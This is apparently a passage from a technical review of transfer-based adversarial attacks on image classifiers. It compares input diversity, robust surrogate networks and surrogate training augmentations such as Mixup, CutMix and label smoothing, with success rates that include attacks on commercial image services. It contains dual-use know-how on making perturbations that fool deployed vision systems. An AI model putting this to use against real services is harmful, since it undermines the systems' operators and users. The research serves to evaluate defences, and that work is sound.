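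The two robust surrogates there were also poor ones even without DI. Perturbations made on them succeeded against ordinary victims 29.1% and 24.9% of the time, compared with 83.9% for those made on an ordinary ResNet-18. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by how well they resisted direct attack and found no reliable relation between that ranking and how well perturbations made on them transferred, so a more robust surrogate can't be assumed to be a better one.

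On CIFAR-100, the effect nearly disappeared. DI changed attack success by −0.1 to +1.5 points on all seven surrogates, six of which were robust, and the LGC rule was correct for only three of the seven.

Small pictures may leave resizing little room to do harm, but all the CIFAR-100 victims were also adversarially trained, while the ImageNet victims in the main experiment were not. On CIFAR-10, DI made attacks from one robust surrogate 6.8 points less successful against an ordinary VGG-16 and 0.1 points more successful against a robust victim. The harm might therefore depend on the victim not being adversarially trained. Jiang and Chen acknowledge that their experiments can't separate this explanation from the size of the pictures.

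### What this means for testing defences

Researchers often test a defence by attacking it with perturbations made on another network. Jiang and Chen warn that leaving DI on by default when that network is robust may weaken the attack, making the defence look stronger than it is.

The warning is reasonable, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Many defences are adversarially trained, and against such victims the harm from DI disappeared on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The ImageNet experiments didn't pair a robust surrogate with a robust victim, so they don't show how much DI would distort that kind of test. Testers can run the attack with and without DI and report the higher success rate, so they don't need to predict the effect.

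The choice of surrogate may matter more than the choice of augmentation. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), a plain iterative attack using an adversarially trained Swin as the surrogate succeeded 78.5% of the time on average against four victim models. The paper cautions that a rate this high can reflect a well-chosen surrogate, so it is weak evidence of the attack method's quality.

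As of October 2026, no independent replication of the Scissors Effect seems to have appeared. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues is not one, because it tested input transformations only with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Repeating the experiments shouldn't require training any networks, because the robust surrogates are public and a download page titled *Scissors Effect* supplies the five ordinary CIFAR networks that Jiang and Chen trained themselves.

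## Does augmenting the surrogate's training data have the same effect?

The attacks described so far alter the image while computing the perturbation and leave the surrogate's weights unchanged. An attacker could instead train the surrogate on altered images, then attack it without augmentation. This might also be expected to improve transfer, since training on altered images usually makes a network more accurate on new photographs, and a network with fewer quirks should produce perturbations that are less specific to it.

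Most of the evidence suggests that augmenting the surrogate's training data makes perturbations transfer less well. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained surrogates with four common augmentations, and perturbations crafted on nearly all of them transferred worse than those crafted on surrogates trained without augmentation.

### Four ways to train a surrogate

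Of the four, Mixup and CutMix mix images and their labels, Cutout masks part of the image, and label smoothing changes only the label. At its strongest setting here, label smoothing means a picture of a cat in a ten-class dataset is labeled 50% cat and about 5.6% each of the other nine classes.

Zhang and colleagues used each method at five strengths, with Mixup and CutMix altering 10% of the training images at the weakest and 90% at the strongest. They trained ResNet-18 surrogates from scratch on CIFAR-10. For ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they fine-tuned ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet. They then attacked the surrogates with PGD, a close relative of I-FGSM, without augmenting the image.

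The table averages their untargeted success rates over four ordinarily trained victims and three training runs. The budget is 8 for CIFAR-10 and 16 for ImageNette. The accuracy columns show how often the surrogate classified new, clean images correctly in a single run.

| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 transfer | ImageNette accuracy | ImageNette transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
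| Ordinary | 94.4% | 81.1% | 96.7% | 59.1% |
| Cutout, weakest | 95.1% | 80.3% | 96.9% | 59.1% |
| Cutout, strongest | 95.8% | 65.4% | 97.0% | 54.5% |
| Mixup, weakest | 95.0% | 59.9% | 97.1% | 41.2% |
| Mixup, strongest | 96.1% | 33.5% | 97.6% | 25.4% |
| Label smoothing, weakest | 94.8% | 50.4% | 97.5% | 26.5% |
| Label smoothing, strongest | 94.4% | 52.9% | 98.0% | 19.0% |
| CutMix, weakest | 95.5% | 48.1% | 97.1% | 32.4% |
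| CutMix, strongest | 95.9% | 19.1% | 97.7% | 16.6% |

Training the CIFAR-10 surrogate with strong CutMix raises its accuracy by 1.5 points but lowers transfer by 62 points. Targeted attacks decline even more in proportion, from 46.1% to 3.0% at the same budget. Mixing only a tenth of the training images lowers transfer by 21 to 33 points on CIFAR-10. Weak Cutout is the only setting that barely reduces transfer.

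Some of the loss depends on the attack. Zhang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients. Weak label smoothing then reduced transferability by about 8 points, compared with 31 under PGD. The 8-point drop is about as large as the variation between training runs. Strong CutMix still reduced transferability by 44 points, so the use of PGD can't fully explain CutMix's poor result.

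Unlike DI, none of the four augmentations resizes or shifts the image. Zhang and colleagues describe their ordinary surrogates as trained without augmentation, but 94.4% accuracy is high for a ResNet-18 trained only on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. They may have used the usual random crops and flips throughout. The experiment therefore tests mixing, masking and softer labels, and provides little evidence about training on shifted images.

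### Smoothness and gradient similarity

Zhang and colleagues explain their results with two quantities, the surrogate's smoothness and its gradient similarity to the victim. They measure smoothness using the Hessian matrix $\nabla_x^2 J_f(x,y)$, which describes how the gradient of the surrogate's loss changes as each pixel value changes. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upwards most. They average this curvature over images, and a smaller average means a smoother network. Gradient similarity is the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's at the clean image.

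A bound adapted from earlier work connects both to transfer. Let $f$ be the surrogate and $h$ the victim, and let $u$ and $v$ be their gradients, each scaled to length 1. If the cosine between them is $S$, then $u$ and $v$ are $\sqrt{2-2S}$ apart. For any perturbation $\delta$ of Euclidean length at most ε, it follows that

$$\delta\cdot v \ \ge\ \delta\cdot u - \epsilon\sqrt{2-2S}.$$

So a perturbation that moves far along the surrogate's gradient also moves some way along the victim's, and the shortfall shrinks as the two gradients become more alike.

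Curvature comes in because a gradient gives only a straight-line estimate of the loss. With an allowance for curvature, a perturbation that fools the surrogate must have $\delta\cdot u$ of at least some value $c_f$, and one with $\delta\cdot v$ above some value $c_h$ is certain to fool the victim. A smoother surrogate has a higher $c_f$, because less of the rise in its loss can come from bending. Any perturbation that fools the surrogate therefore also fools the victim if

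$$c_f - c_h > \epsilon\sqrt{2-2S}.$$

The full theorem gives a probability instead. Suppose the attack fails on the surrogate with probability at most α, and the two networks misclassify clean images at rates $\gamma_f$ and $\gamma_h$. The same reasoning then gives

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\gamma_f-\gamma_h-\frac{\epsilon(1+\alpha)-(1-\alpha)\big(c_f-\epsilon\sqrt{2-2S}\big)}{\epsilon-c_h},$$

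where $S$ is now the lowest cosine on any image. Smoother surrogates and more similar gradients both raise the right-hand side.

For real networks, though, the right-hand side is very probably below zero. A perturbation of length ε can't go further than ε along any gradient, so $c_f$ is at most ε. If $c_h$ isn't negative, the bound is therefore uninformative unless $S$ exceeds 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between an ordinary ResNet-18 and an ordinary VGG-16 was 0.141, and none of the specially trained surrogates in that comparison reached 0.23 with any victim. The proof also has a gap, because Zhang and colleagues measure curvature only at natural images, while the proof depends on the curvature all the way from the clean image to the perturbed one. The theorem is best read as a reason to measure these two quantities.

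### Why would mixing images spoil the gradient?

Similarity fell with all four augmentations on CIFAR-10, and generally fell further as they got stronger. In a comparison with an ordinary VGG-16, cosine similarity dropped from 0.141 to 0.103 with Cutout, 0.047 with label smoothing, 0.036 with CutMix and 0.035 with Mixup. Results on ImageNette were similar, except that Cutout made no clear difference. Those surrogates had already learned from whole ImageNet images, and hiding a few pixels during fine-tuning may not have undone that.

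The effects on smoothness varied more. Mixup, CutMix and Cutout mostly made the CIFAR-10 surrogates less smooth and had no consistent effect on the ImageNette ones. Label smoothing made surrogates smoother on both datasets, but adversarial examples crafted on them still transferred worse.

Zhang and colleagues propose that the cause is a shift in the training distribution. Two networks trained on the same kind of data should have more similar gradients, on average, than two trained on different kinds. A network trained with Mixup learns how its output should change as an image of a cat is blended into one of a car, which an ordinary victim network is not trained to do. In support, they note that the three augmentations that change labels lowered similarity most.

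The hypothesis is hard to refute as worded, because it predicts only that similarity is "likely" to fall if the two distributions are far enough apart, and Zhang and colleagues don't measure how far apart they are. But it also implies that a surrogate trained the same way as the victim should regain its similarity, which can be tested. The surrogate did so in all five cases they tried. Against a VGG-16 trained with Mixup, the cosine similarity was 0.038 for an ordinary surrogate and 0.160 for one trained with Mixup.

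Transfer didn't follow, however. The table shows untargeted success against VGG-16 victims trained in four different ways.

| Victim's training | Ordinary surrogate | Surrogate trained like the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 76.3% | 79.1% |
| Mixup | 69.3% | 54.4% |
| CutMix | 79.5% | 54.6% |
| Label smoothing | 72.3% | 46.7% |

With Mixup, similarity quadrupled but success fell by 15 points, which the surrogate's rougher loss could explain. Roughness can't explain the last row, where the matched surrogate did 26 points worse even though it should be smoother and its gradient was very slightly closer to the victim's. The similarity and transfer figures may come from different augmentation strengths, and PGD seems to work poorly on label-smoothed surrogates. Even so, these results support the hypothesis about similarity but cast doubt on whether greater similarity improves transfer.

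Across all the surrogates, including some trained without augmentation, the two quantities together accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in transfer, depending on the victim and budget. Similarity was the better predictor, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.92. This is not very surprising, because similarity is the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's, which gives a first estimate of how much a small step on the surrogate will raise the victim's loss. An attacker can't measure it without access to the victim.

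### A little robustness

Adversarial training also alters the training images, but it has the opposite effect when the alterations are small. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) found that networks trained on very small adversarial perturbations make better surrogates than ordinary ones. With larger training perturbations, the advantage shrinks and can disappear.

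Zhang and colleagues explain the peak as a trade-off. Adversarial training minimises the worst loss within its training budget $r$. Where a training image sits at a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero and

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le r} J(x+\delta,y) \ \approx\ J(x,y) + \tfrac12\,\sigma r^2,$$

with σ the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The training therefore penalises curvature. When they measured both quantities at rising budgets, curvature dropped steeply at first and then levelled off, while similarity to ordinary victims declined gradually. A small budget thus buys a lot of smoothness for little similarity, and a large one keeps losing similarity after the smoothness has run out.

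Both trends were measured, but the claim that they cause the peak is an inference, since adversarial training changes much else about a network. Zhang and colleagues also conjecture that similarity falls because larger training perturbations produce more images unlike anything in the natural data, but they didn't measure how many of their adversarial examples were like this.

The peak itself has good independent support. Among Jiang and Chen's ResNet-50s, attacks on Swin succeeded most often when they were made on the network adversarially trained with the smallest perturbation budget. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) used two ResNets adversarially trained with a small Euclidean budget of 0.01, and reports that targeted attacks transferred much better from them than from ordinary surrogates. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which tested 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of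 16, attacks made on adversarially trained surrogates lowered victims' accuracy more than attacks made on ordinary ones.

This is consistent with *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, which found no reliable link on CIFAR-10 between a defended network's robustness and its value as a surrogate. The paper reports correlations between −0.5 and 0.5, but it used only ten networks, one from each tenth of the ranking, which is too few to tell a correlation of 0.5 from zero. All ten were defended, so a peak among barely robust networks wouldn't have shown up.

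### Commercial services

An earlier study, *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), seemed to show that the surrogate's training data hardly matters. The researchers attacked image services run by Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. They combined different surrogates, training methods and attacks into 180 settings, made 200 adversarial images with each, and used regression to estimate the average effect of each choice.

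Training the surrogate on augmented images raised the share of misclassified objects by 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.5. The estimates varied with the task and the other factors in the regression, but none exceeded 1.4 points in either direction. The choice of attack mattered far more, with FGSM beating PGD by 7 points. Mao and colleagues concluded that the surrogate-level factors interact chaotically and that finding a good surrogate takes trial and error.

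Zhang and colleagues sent their own ImageNette images to three of the same services and say their results contradict this. The table shows untargeted success at a budget of 16.

| Surrogate's training | Amazon | Baidu | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.4% | 53.8% | 52.2% |
| Mixup | 10.8% | 39.6% | 33.8% |
| CutMix | 10.8% | 35.0% | 29.2% |
| Label smoothing | 12.0% | 43.0% | 33.6% |
| Adversarial, training budget 1 | 24.0% | 60.4% | 82.6% |
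| Adversarial, training budget 5 | 16.0% | 53.4% | 60.0% |

The pattern from the laboratory holds up, including the peak. But the two studies can both be right about augmentation, because they tested different kinds. Mao and colleagues used flips, rotations, changes of perspective and colour changes, and never mixed images or softened labels. In the object task, augmentation could also affect only the last layer of half the ResNet surrogates, because those were pretrained and Mao and colleagues adjusted no other layer. The 1.4-point gain was for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, where augmentation could affect every layer.

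The results suggest that training a surrogate with ordinary geometric and colour augmentation has little effect on how well its adversarial examples transfer, and that mixing images or softening labels makes them transfer less well.

### Better classifiers and better surrogates

Despite the analogy between attacks and training, a network that generalises better does not necessarily produce perturbations that generalise better. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between a surrogate's accuracy and its transfer was weak, ranging from −0.26 to 0.29. The most accurate ImageNette surrogate in the first table, with 98.0% accuracy, transferred less than a third as well as the ordinary one. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, pretraining raised surrogates' accuracy by roughly 5%, but lowered untargeted success on objects by 1.8 points while raising targeted success by 2.0.

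Higher accuracy can also accompany better transfer. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network so that small changes to its weights barely raise its loss. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 94.4% to 95.2% and average transfer from 81.1% to 97.1%, without altering any training images. Transfer depends on how a network came to generalise better, which can't be determined from its accuracy on clean images.

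Mixing images can help if a teacher network supplies the labels. *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge* (2022) confirms that standard mixing makes surrogates worse. The paper's method first trains a teacher network, then trains the surrogate to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for each image. These probabilities contain "dark knowledge", such as how much a particular cat resembles a fox. With the teacher's labels, adding mixed images improved transfer further. Standard CutMix, by contrast, labels an image as part car even if the pasted rectangle shows only the road from a photograph of a car. This suggests that the labels cause much of the harm from standard mixing, which would fit Zhang and colleagues' observation that augmentations that change labels reduce similarity most.

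These findings also make it more plausible that the same attacks transferred far worse in some comparisons than in others because the surrogates used newer ResNet-50 weights. If those weights were trained with mixing or label smoothing, the newer networks would be poorer surrogates regardless of the attack.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that heavy augmentation is also why vision transformers tend to be poor surrogates. They compared a standard vision transformer, pretrained on a larger dataset and then trained on ImageNet with Mixup and other augmentations, with one trained on ImageNet alone using sharpness-aware minimisation. The standard network was more accurate (84.5% against 80.2%), but its perturbations fooled six victims only 38.9% of the time on average, compared with 60.6% for the other. The two networks differ in training data, augmentation and training method, so the comparison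 can't show that augmentation caused the difference.

Augmenting the surrogate's training data and augmenting the input during the attack are separate choices. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the standard transformer with DI and momentum instead of PGD, its average rose from 38.9% to 66.9%, so an attack that altered its inputs still helped when the network had been trained on heavily altered images. The other transformer gained about as much, from 60.6% to 88.0%.
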